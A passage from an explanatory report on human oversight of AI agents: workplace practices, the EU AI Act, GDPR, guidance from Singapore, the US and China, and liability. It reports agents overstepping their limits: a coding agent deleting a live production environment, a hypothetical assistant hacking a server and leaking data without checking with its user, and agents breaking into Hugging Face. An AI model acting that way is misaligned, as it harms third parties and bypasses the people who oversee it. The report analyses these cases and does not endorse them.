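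Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks and making them take breaks. A schedule works even if people don't notice their attention slipping, unlike training them to notice it. This matters because Dissanayake and colleagues found, in a preliminary study of 12 people, that users often didn't realize their oversight had lapsed. But with rotation, each new overseer has to learn what the last one knew about how the agent tends to behave.

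Overseers could keep their skills by regularly doing the work without AI. The clerk might settle every complaint by hand on Fridays, which would be slower but keep her familiar with how lamps break. This fits the finding that advanced programmers caught more of an agent's hidden defects than beginners did, but that finding doesn't show how much practice a clerk would need.

Employers can also plant known mistakes among the agent's actions to see whether people catch them, which may improve attention as well as measure it. In the experiments reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with planted ones. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often the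 researchers planted each one. A shop that planted only refunds for dropped lamps might therefore do little to help its clerk spot forged receipts.

Planting mistakes may not be the best use of the money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it didn't help detect more cancers than having two people read each scan. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may try to do well on the planted mistakes instead of catching real ones. For example, a clerk whose bonus depended on catching planted refunds would have good reason to learn how to recognize them.

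## What do laws and official frameworks require?

No general law requires a company to filter its agent's approval prompts, hold the agent's payments for a day, or give the person supervising it enough time to check its work. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It makes human oversight a legal duty for certain uses of AI, but companies don't have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest. Singapore, the United States and China have also published a good deal about agents, but most of it is voluntary guidance.

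### Which agents the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act does not define AI agents, but the European Commission holds that the Act covers them because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough. This position is not binding, and the Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) suggests that lawmakers left agents undefined on purpose, so that the law wouldn't need updating whenever the technology changed.

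How much the Act demands depends mainly on what a system is for. It bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, of which there are two kinds:

- **Annex I systems** are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or are such products themselves.
- **Annex III systems** have a purpose that appears on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

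The Annex III list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so an agent can do serious damage without being classified as high-risk. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Nannini and colleagues list nothing that would make an ordinary coding agent high-risk, so the Act's oversight duties would probably not have applied to Kiro even if they had already been in effect.

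The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026 according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for Annex I systems begin on August 2, 2028. The delay came partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep updated.

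Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that an Annex III system on the market before the new date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A supplier therefore has a reason to launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 rather than January 2028. How long the advantage lasts depends on what counts as a substantial modification, which Nannini and colleagues identify as a particular difficulty for agents because their behavior can drift during use.

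### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. If the lamp shop buys its refund agent from a software company, the company is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

Article 14 is addressed to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its level of autonomy and its setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

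- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Most of this corresponds to two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer, causal power and epistemic access. Apart from automation bias, the article barely addresses influences on the overseer's state of mind, such as exhaustion or a bonus that depends on speed.

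Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It does require two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it (the law can waive this for police and border control). For other high-risk systems, it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and step in when needed. A manager who sets an agent's limits and audits a sample of its decisions could well satisfy the article, while a clerk who spends nine seconds approving each action might not.

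Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. "Necessary support" might include enough time for each decision, but the article doesn't specify this.

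Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a gap between the two articles. A provider can meet its duty by specifying oversight measures for the deployer, but on their reading nothing clearly obliges the deployer to carry out those measures. It seems at least as natural to read Article 26 as creating that obligation. It leaves deployers free to organize their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which presumes that deployers will implement the measures.

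It is harder to say how good the oversight has to be. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and DG Humana reports that the Commission's advisers called in November 2026 for "meaningful" oversight, but an employer can't tell from either word how many mistakes an overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting a clear standard for effectiveness as an unsolved problem, along with deciding when an overseer understands a system well enough or is aware enough of her own bias.

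### Is the refund agent high-risk?

An AI agent that handles complaints and refunds is almost certainly not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because Annex III doesn't list those uses. Nannini and colleagues say that customer service agents that process refunds fall under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* notes an exception for tools that only assist an employee who gives the final answer, so a shop's customers need no notice if a clerk writes to them herself.

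Articles 14 and 26 therefore don't apply to the refund agent. A shop can give its clerk nine seconds for each refund, or use no clerk, without breaching either article.

A fairly small change in the agent's job could alter this. If the agent decided which customers could pay in installments, it might be assessing their creditworthiness, which is on the list. The list also includes managing workers, which could include rating the clerk's performance.

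Now suppose the agent reads job applications and ranks the candidates for its owner, who then chooses whom to interview. Recruitment is on the list, so the agent is high-risk for this purpose.

| Under the AI Act | Handling refunds | Ranking job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Customers must know they are dealing with AI | The shop must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them |
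| **Human oversight** | No duty | Articles 14 and 26 apply |
| **Logs** | No duty | The shop must keep them for at least six months |
| **Explanation** | No right | Rejected applicants can ask what part the system played |
| **Start date** | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |

Giving the owner the final say doesn't change how a system is classified. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, and it treats a tool that ranks job candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override it. Otherwise, a provider could escape the rules by adding an approval button.

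The Act exempts systems that perform only minor tasks, such as converting applications to another format or spotting duplicates. Scoring or ranking candidates does not count as minor, nor does marking documents as "useful" or "less useful". A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate them, is never exempt.

A provider might try to qualify for the exemption by splitting the work among several agents. One would extract the candidates' qualifications, another would compare them with the job description, and a third would send the invitations. Under its draft guidelines, the Commission would assess the three as a single system and would not exempt the first agent just because its task was simple. Even once final, Commission guidelines don't bind the courts.

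The shop might also become the provider. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a user who puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of building an agent to sift CVs. The shop would then need a risk management system, detailed technical documentation, a formal declaration that the agent meets the requirements, and an entry in an EU database. It might take on these duties unknowingly by asking a general-purpose agent to rank applicants.

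### The right concerning automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has been binding since 2018, can already apply to AI agents. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, present their side, and contest the decision.

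Refusing a €45 refund is probably not significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, although the customer could argue that it affects her legal right to her money. Rejecting a job application is a much clearer case. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, and Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that AI recruitment agents trigger.

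Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't cover a decision in which a person takes a real part. This gives companies an incentive to involve a person at the lowest possible cost. To try to prevent this, guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require the person's involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

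In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, the agent's ranking of job applicants might be the decision if the shop's owner interviews the top five and never opens the other applications.

The AI Act and the GDPR treat the person in the loop differently. A high-risk system remains subject to the AI Act even if a person is added, and the Act also sets requirements for that person's competence. Under the GDPR, adding a person can take a decision outside Article 22, so it is important to establish what the person actually did.

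### Where the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles for the people involved. AI agents fit none of these assumptions well, even where Article 14 clearly applies.

Agents can act too quickly for Article 14, which relies on a person noticing that something is wrong and intervening. An agent could reject 300 applicants before anyone had read the first rejection, and several agents working together make this problem worse. But the article also requires oversight measures to suit the system's level of autonomy, so a provider could, for example, have the agent hold rejections for two days so that the owner can review them. Gardhouse and colleagues add that extensive oversight is costly, but the Act requires it only for uses that lawmakers considered dangerous.

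Stopping an agent is also less useful than the Act suggests. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an emergency switch works only if someone can specify its triggers in advance. This is true of automatic switches, but a person can press a stop button for an unforeseen reason if she notices the problem in time. Their stronger objection is that a system can return to a safe state only if one exists, and there may be none after an agent has taken an irreversible action. For example, a rejected applicant may already have accepted another job.

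The Act also classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, but many agents have no single purpose. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission's draft would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if other materials suggest such uses are feasible. This would stop a provider from advertising an agent for "all your office work" while excluding recruitment in the small print. But it also gives providers a reason to exclude recruitment in all their materials, and a small shop that used the agent for hiring anyway might then take on the provider's duties.

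Responsibility is divided further when one company makes the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it. The agent's provider has to help overseers understand its limitations, which depend heavily on a model that another company trained. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that model makers have to disclose enough for the provider to do this. The Digital Omnibus helps somewhat. If someone changes a system's purpose and so makes it high-risk, the original provider must supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A company that did so anyway would become the legal provider of an agent it can't inspect.

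Nannini and colleagues draw the most drastic conclusion, arguing that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behavior drifts in ways its provider can't trace. On this view, the Act is strict enough to keep such agents off the market if authorities enforced it. They advise providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The lamp shop's inventory would show that the agent that pays refunds can also access the inbox where job applications arrive.

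### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's government has written guidance specifically for agents. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary. It asks organizations to "define significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list its four triggers for approval, which might look like this in the lamp shop:

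- **High-stakes decisions:** The agent wants to refund a €4,000 order from a hotel.
- **Irreversible actions:** The payment would go through a service whose transfers nobody can reverse.
- **Outlier behavior:** The agent is suddenly paying ten times as many refunds as usual.
- **Boundaries set by the user:** The owner wants to see every complaint that mentions an electric shock.

These triggers depend on the action and its circumstances, whereas the AI Act's oversight duties depend on the system's purpose. Singapore's framework therefore applies to the refund agent, which the Act's oversight duties do not cover. It would also apply to a coding agent about to delete a live database. But a shop would not break the law by ignoring the framework.

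The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of expert opinion with no legal force. Bengio and colleagues produced it after a conference in Singapore in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, and Principle 10 deals with human oversight. Since people can't approve every action in a long chain, the principle calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also allows people to monitor the agent as it works, review its decisions in batches, or have other AI systems help them.

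Principle 10 also allows organizations to relax their approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. This is sensible, but reliability is harder to show than it may appear. If the refund agent makes no mistakes in 500 cases, the shop can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.6%. At 2,000 decisions a week, that could still mean up to 12 mistakes, and the 500 cases are weak evidence of how the agent will handle kinds of complaint they didn't include.

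Bengio and colleagues are more specific than the AI Act about who should do what. Developers should build in ways for an agent to pause and ask, and deployers should choose where it must do so. When agents delegate to other agents, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should maintain oversight along the whole chain. Under Principle 8, people must also be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, through mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in should undo its effects where necessary.

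### The United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 14. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose AI guidance is voluntary, has been collecting views on the security of agents. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies argued in their March 2026 responses against asking people to approve every action. Microsoft wanted agents to refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person, while Anthropic and Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a central weakness. These companies sell agents and benefit from fewer interruptions, but experiments on approval prompts give their argument some support.

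In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which is also guidance.

Some binding rules come from the states, such as California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which are due to apply from January 1, 2027. They cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Like the GDPR, they apply only if technology replaces or largely replaces human judgment, but they define human involvement more exactly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyze it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who spent nine seconds on each job applicant would probably fail this test. Like Annex III, the regulations do not cover refunds.

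The White House has relied on voluntary commitments from companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These commitments to check themselves could make the companies' agents safer before anyone buys them, but they don't give a lamp shop's clerk more time or give its customers a right to reach a person.

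### China

China has a binding rule similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. Under its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests. They can also refuse to have such a decision made by automated means alone.

China's measures specific to agents are mostly guidance and policy. According to Bengio and colleagues, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" over highly autonomous operations. In industry commitments from February 2026, major Chinese developers promised to show users the whole chain of an agent's actions and to alert them to critical ones. The alerts matter more, since few users will read the whole chain. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China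 issued an opinion on agents whose title mentions both standardizing their use and promoting innovation.

More binding rules may follow. China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

### Do oversight duties protect people or excuse bad systems?

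Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws in them. The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. The second follows from the first. The promise of oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency adopts it without dealing with what is wrong with it. The agency and the company that sold the algorithm can then point to the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes. (Who is legally liable for the harm is a separate question.)

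The housing clerk who has twelve seconds for each applicant illustrates Green's worry. A city might hesitate to let software rank families for housing by itself. With a clerk nominally in charge, the same ranking may look like a human decision, which makes it harder to ask whether the city should use the software at all.

The evidence on approval prompts, especially Anthropic's experiment, gives considerable support to Green's first claim. The second is harder to test because we would need to know which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have promised human oversight.

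Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Providers of high-risk systems must also meet requirements such as accuracy, robustness and data quality, and Article 14 presents oversight largely as a way to deal with the remaining risks. The Act also bans some uses regardless of who supervises them. These rules answer part of the criticism, but the Commission's draft guidelines make clear that high-risk systems are not prohibited, so a system that meets the requirements can go into use even if its oversight is ineffective in practice.

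Another reply is that people supervise badly mainly because their employers give them an impossible job. People did much better in Yan's experiment, where they saw only a few clearly worded prompts, which suggests that better conditions can help a good deal. This is compatible with Green's position that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

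Human involvement can also mean reviewing individual decisions on appeal, as well as catching mistakes in a stream of decisions. An applicant who contests her rejection gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the system, and the reviewer can look into one case properly. Most research on automation bias doesn't deal with appeals, so its discouraging results may not apply to them. But an appeal helps only people who know or suspect that something went wrong. Somebody whom the agent ranked 40th out of 200 may assume that 39 others were better and not appeal.

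Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that any human oversight it plans is supported by evidence. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The second stage suits a welfare office much better than a lamp shop, because a shop's hiring methods hardly need public approval.

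The AI Act already contains something like the first stage. Before using a high-risk system, some deployers, mainly public bodies, must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight, but they don't have to show that the oversight works. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that many high-risk uses, including managing employees, don't require this assessment.

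The technical standard on human oversight could fill part of this gap by requiring providers to plant realistic mistakes in a system's output, have typical overseers review it at the pace the deployer intends, and publish the share of mistakes they catch. A buyer could then see, for example, that reviewers missed eight in ten of an agent's bad rankings. The European standards bodies had not published the standard by October 2026, so they could still include such a test.

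## Who answers for harm done by a supervised agent?

Oversight duties determine who must supervise an AI agent, but not who must pay or who deserves blame when it causes harm anyway. Suppose a fraudster finds a €480 lamp order in an email account he has hacked. Posing as the customer, he sends the shop a photograph of a broken lamp that he found online and asks for the refund on a different card. The shop's AI agent confirms that the order exists, accepts the photograph and sends a clerk an approval prompt. The prompt's summary includes the amount and "damage confirmed" but omits the change of card. The clerk has nine seconds for each refund, so she approves it, and the shop never recovers the money.

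### Gaps and crumple zones

Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm and no one both controlled its actions and could have foreseen the harm. The clerk had some control over the payment because it needed her approval, but she saw no reason in the summary to refuse it. The agent's provider may have known that its summaries leave things out, but had no part in this payment. The owner chose the agent and set the pace of the queue, but never imagined this trick.

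The gap here is narrower than it looks. As The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* points out, negligence law requires someone to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Every shopkeeper knows that some people make false claims and can expect a clerk with only nine seconds to miss them, so the owner bears considerable responsibility.

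In another example from The Business Times, the gap is wider. A user tells her assistant to book a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that it would normally have checked with her first, but that she was presumably asleep and the class might fill up. She never asked it to hack anything, and the company that made the model may never have heard of the server's owner. Gaps like this should shrink as incidents accumulate, because each incident makes the next easier to foresee. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* makes this point about agents that hack other companies.

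The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described nearly the opposite problem, in which the wrong person takes the blame. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame for a system they could barely control, and this protects the system and the companies behind it.

In the lamp shop, the log shows the clerk's name next to the approval. The owner may sincerely conclude that she was careless and fire her. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware describes the same pattern, in which reviewers with a long queue and little explanation click through it and are then blamed for decisions the system had in effect already made. Firing the clerk is unfair to her, and it doesn't fix the problem, because her replacement will get the same summaries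 and the same nine seconds and will probably approve the next fraud too.

### Does the word "agent" move the blame?

Timaite and Castelle, who hold that agency is inseparable from accountability, argue that companies can benefit from convincing the public that their models are agents, because blame for what the software does can then pass from the company to an opaque neural network. This is an argument about incentives, and we can find out whether shifting blame this way works by looking at what happens when companies try it.

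In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Air Canada's chatbot advised Moffatt to book at full price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

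The claim that Air Canada's chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which made the case famous, is Rivers's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to. The airline itself argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", which would include its human staff. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that companies use the supposed autonomy of their software to avoid liability, though it does show that one tribunal firmly rejected that defence.

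Calling a program an "agent" is also a poor way to escape legal blame. A legal agent acts on behalf of a principal, who commonly has to answer for what the agent does. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an influential summary of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not an agent, which also tends to leave the user responsible. The term can also expose another company to a claim. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that it was itself the employers' agent.

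The main appeals decision on AI agents so far, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, moved responsibility towards the user. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome, and sued in November 2025 under a federal anti-hacking law. A district court barred the assistant from the site in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned the ban on August 4. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and *Tool or Intruder?* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) explains that the court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the assistant as a tool, however advanced. The user's own browser sent every request to Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and returned instructions, so the court found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site.

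The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary ban under hacking law, and the judges wrote that they were not establishing a new legal regime for agentic AI. Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service. But a company that wanted to avoid responsibility for its agent's actions would learn from this case to call the agent a tool.

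Two lawsuits against OpenAI could test the matter more directly. Both followed the company's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and other systems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing under California law and argues that OpenAI can't escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". Florida's attorney general is suing both the company and Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI responded to the nonprofit by defending its own conduct, saying it had published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that failed its safety standards. OpenAI has attributed the Hugging Face break-in to "models resorting to misaligned strategies". This explanation of what went wrong isn't necessarily an excuse.

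The outcome of these cases may still depend on a responsibility gap. The federal hacking law requires intent, and The Indian Express reports that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program causes an intrusion that no human intended. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close this gap with their AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make anyone who knowingly operates an agent liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. It would also make a developer liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards if the developer knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. In the House, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

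Companies have so far had little success in blaming the machine, but people and companies can more easily shift blame to one another. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the lamp shop had signed such terms, it would find it hard to recover the €480 from the provider even if the misleading summary was the provider's fault.

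### What California's law rules out

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became this law, found no example of anyone succeeding with this defense.

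The business groups that opposed the bill, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might refuse to hear any evidence about the AI. Legislators responded by specifying that defendants may still dispute what caused the harm or whether it was foreseeable, and may present evidence that someone else was at fault.

This leaves much of the responsibility gap open. A company can't defend itself by blaming the agent, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which may work just as well in a negligence case. Allowing defendants to argue that others were at fault makes sense when a provider sold a faulty agent, but it also lets a provider blame whoever approved the action.

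### What the EU's product rules cover

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further by not requiring the injured person to prove that anyone was careless. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. The injured person must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If this is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once she has shown that it is likely, though the company can rebut the presumption.

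Several provisions suit AI agents well. A manufacturer normally escapes liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software, or a missing safety update, that was still within the manufacturer's control. A contract also can't limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person, so a "solely responsible" clause won't defeat her claim.

The directive also weakens one kind of crumple zone. Suppose a defective agent at an online photo service deletes a customer's family pictures after an employee clicks "approve". The agent's manufacturer can't reduce the customer's compensation on the grounds that the employee should have caught the mistake. But if the customer was supervising her own agent and clicked "approve" herself, a court may reduce her compensation if it finds her partly at fault. She may not be, since most of the professional testers in Anthropic's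 experiment also approved a dangerous command. Still, the possibility of paying less gives manufacturers a reason to ask for approval often, because each click could be evidence against the user.

None of this would help the lamp shop, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. A shop's loss from a fraudulent refund doesn't seem to qualify, nor does a customer's loss when an agent wrongly refuses her €45. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which leaves a gap in liability for the most surprising failures.

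For other losses, people depend on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to address gaps in those rules, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). The product rules may take effect late in some countries, because each country has to write them into its own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so (Mondaq, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*). Ireland still hadn't published a draft on December 4 (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

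Under English law, a court may still have to decide whether the clerk was at fault. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarizes a legal task force's conclusion that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system as such, in the way an employer is for an employee's acts. But an employer may be vicariously liable for employees who use AI negligently. Someone suing the shop on that basis would have to argue that the clerk was careless, even if the real problem was the queue. If the claim succeeded, the shop would pay, but the court would have found the clerk at fault. A claimant who can show that the shop itself was negligent in how it set up the work doesn't need to blame her.

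### Who should pay, and what it would make them do

Liability affects oversight because people spend more to prevent losses they will have to bear. Suppose giving the clerk more time would cost the shop €1,000 a month and prevent €1,500 of fraud. A shop that bears the whole loss will pay for the extra time. If it can make somebody else bear half, the extra time saves it only €750, so it is better off leaving the clerk at nine seconds, even though the extra time would prevent more fraud than it costs.

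One approach is to hold whoever owns the process responsible. Wilczek argues that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". The shop's owner would bear the loss, because she decided what the agent could do and how fast the clerk had to work. She would then have good reason to set limits, audit decisions and give the clerk enough time. This fits the tracing condition for meaningful control, as long as she understands the agent. Another executive in ITPro's article wants a named person for every important AI workflow, with the authority to change or suspend it. Without that authority, the named person would be a crumple zone, taking the blame for harm they had little power to prevent.

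Holding the owner responsible works less well for faults that she can't see or repair. She can't rewrite the model, and a provider that never pays for misleading summaries has less reason to improve them. Several of the executives who favor this approach sell software to businesses, so they benefit when their customers carry most of the responsibility. Jerry Caviston of Archive360, however, accepts that a provider may share responsibility for a defect.

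Responsibility could instead depend on who could actually have intervened. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* asks which human or company was in the best position to prevent the harm. This approach is the fairest to the clerk, who would answer only for refunds she had the time and information to judge. An employer who wanted her to share the responsibility would first have to give her that time and information.

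The drawback is that a company can reduce its responsibility by making itself unable to intervene. A provider might choose not to monitor its agents or build a remote stop button so that it could later say it had no way to act. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is a mild example of how much design can matter. Ropes & Gray advises AI companies that they are less likely to face hacking claims if the user's own device stays in contact with the website. Courts would therefore have to consider the control a company should have had as well as the control it kept.

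Strict liability, as in the EU's product rules, avoids most arguments about who could have foreseen or prevented the harm. A provider that pays for defects regardless of fault has reason to fix summaries, send updates and add holds on payments, and it can spread the cost over all its customers. Hawley expects liability to make AI companies "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, although his own bill relies on recklessness and missing safeguards rather than strict liability.

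But if the provider always paid in full, a shop would have little reason to supervise the agent. Liability is also less effective when the damage is greater than a company could pay. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts at a panel in Washington in October discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modeled on an American law for nuclear accidents.

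A combination seems better than any of these alone. The shop would compensate whoever was harmed, because it owns the process and is the easiest to find. It could then recover a share from the provider if the agent was defective, and contracts couldn't remove that right for small businesses with no power to negotiate. Both companies would still have a reason to improve oversight. The drawbacks are that providers would charge more and the two companies would sometimes go to court over their shares.

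The clerk would owe nothing unless she had a fair chance to catch the fraud. Liability law gives her limited protection, though, because customers sue companies far more readily than clerks. She is more likely to lose her bonus or her job, and her employer can decide that quickly, without a court examining the nine seconds.

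## Should agents ever act with no person in control?

Liability rules take effect only after an agent has done harm. Some researchers would rather prevent the gravest harm by never building agents that nobody controls. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a case that runs roughly as follows:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
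2. Fully autonomous agents take this to the limit, because they could override whatever control people tried to keep.
3. People can have the benefits of agents without going that far.
4. Some of the possible harms, above all deaths, are permanent.
5. So nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

The fourth premise is mostly implicit. Mitchell and colleagues treat loss of life as the most serious danger, citing autonomous surgeons and missile systems, but they don't explain why it matters that such harm is permanent. The argument needs this premise because otherwise people could try full autonomy and go back if it turned out badly.

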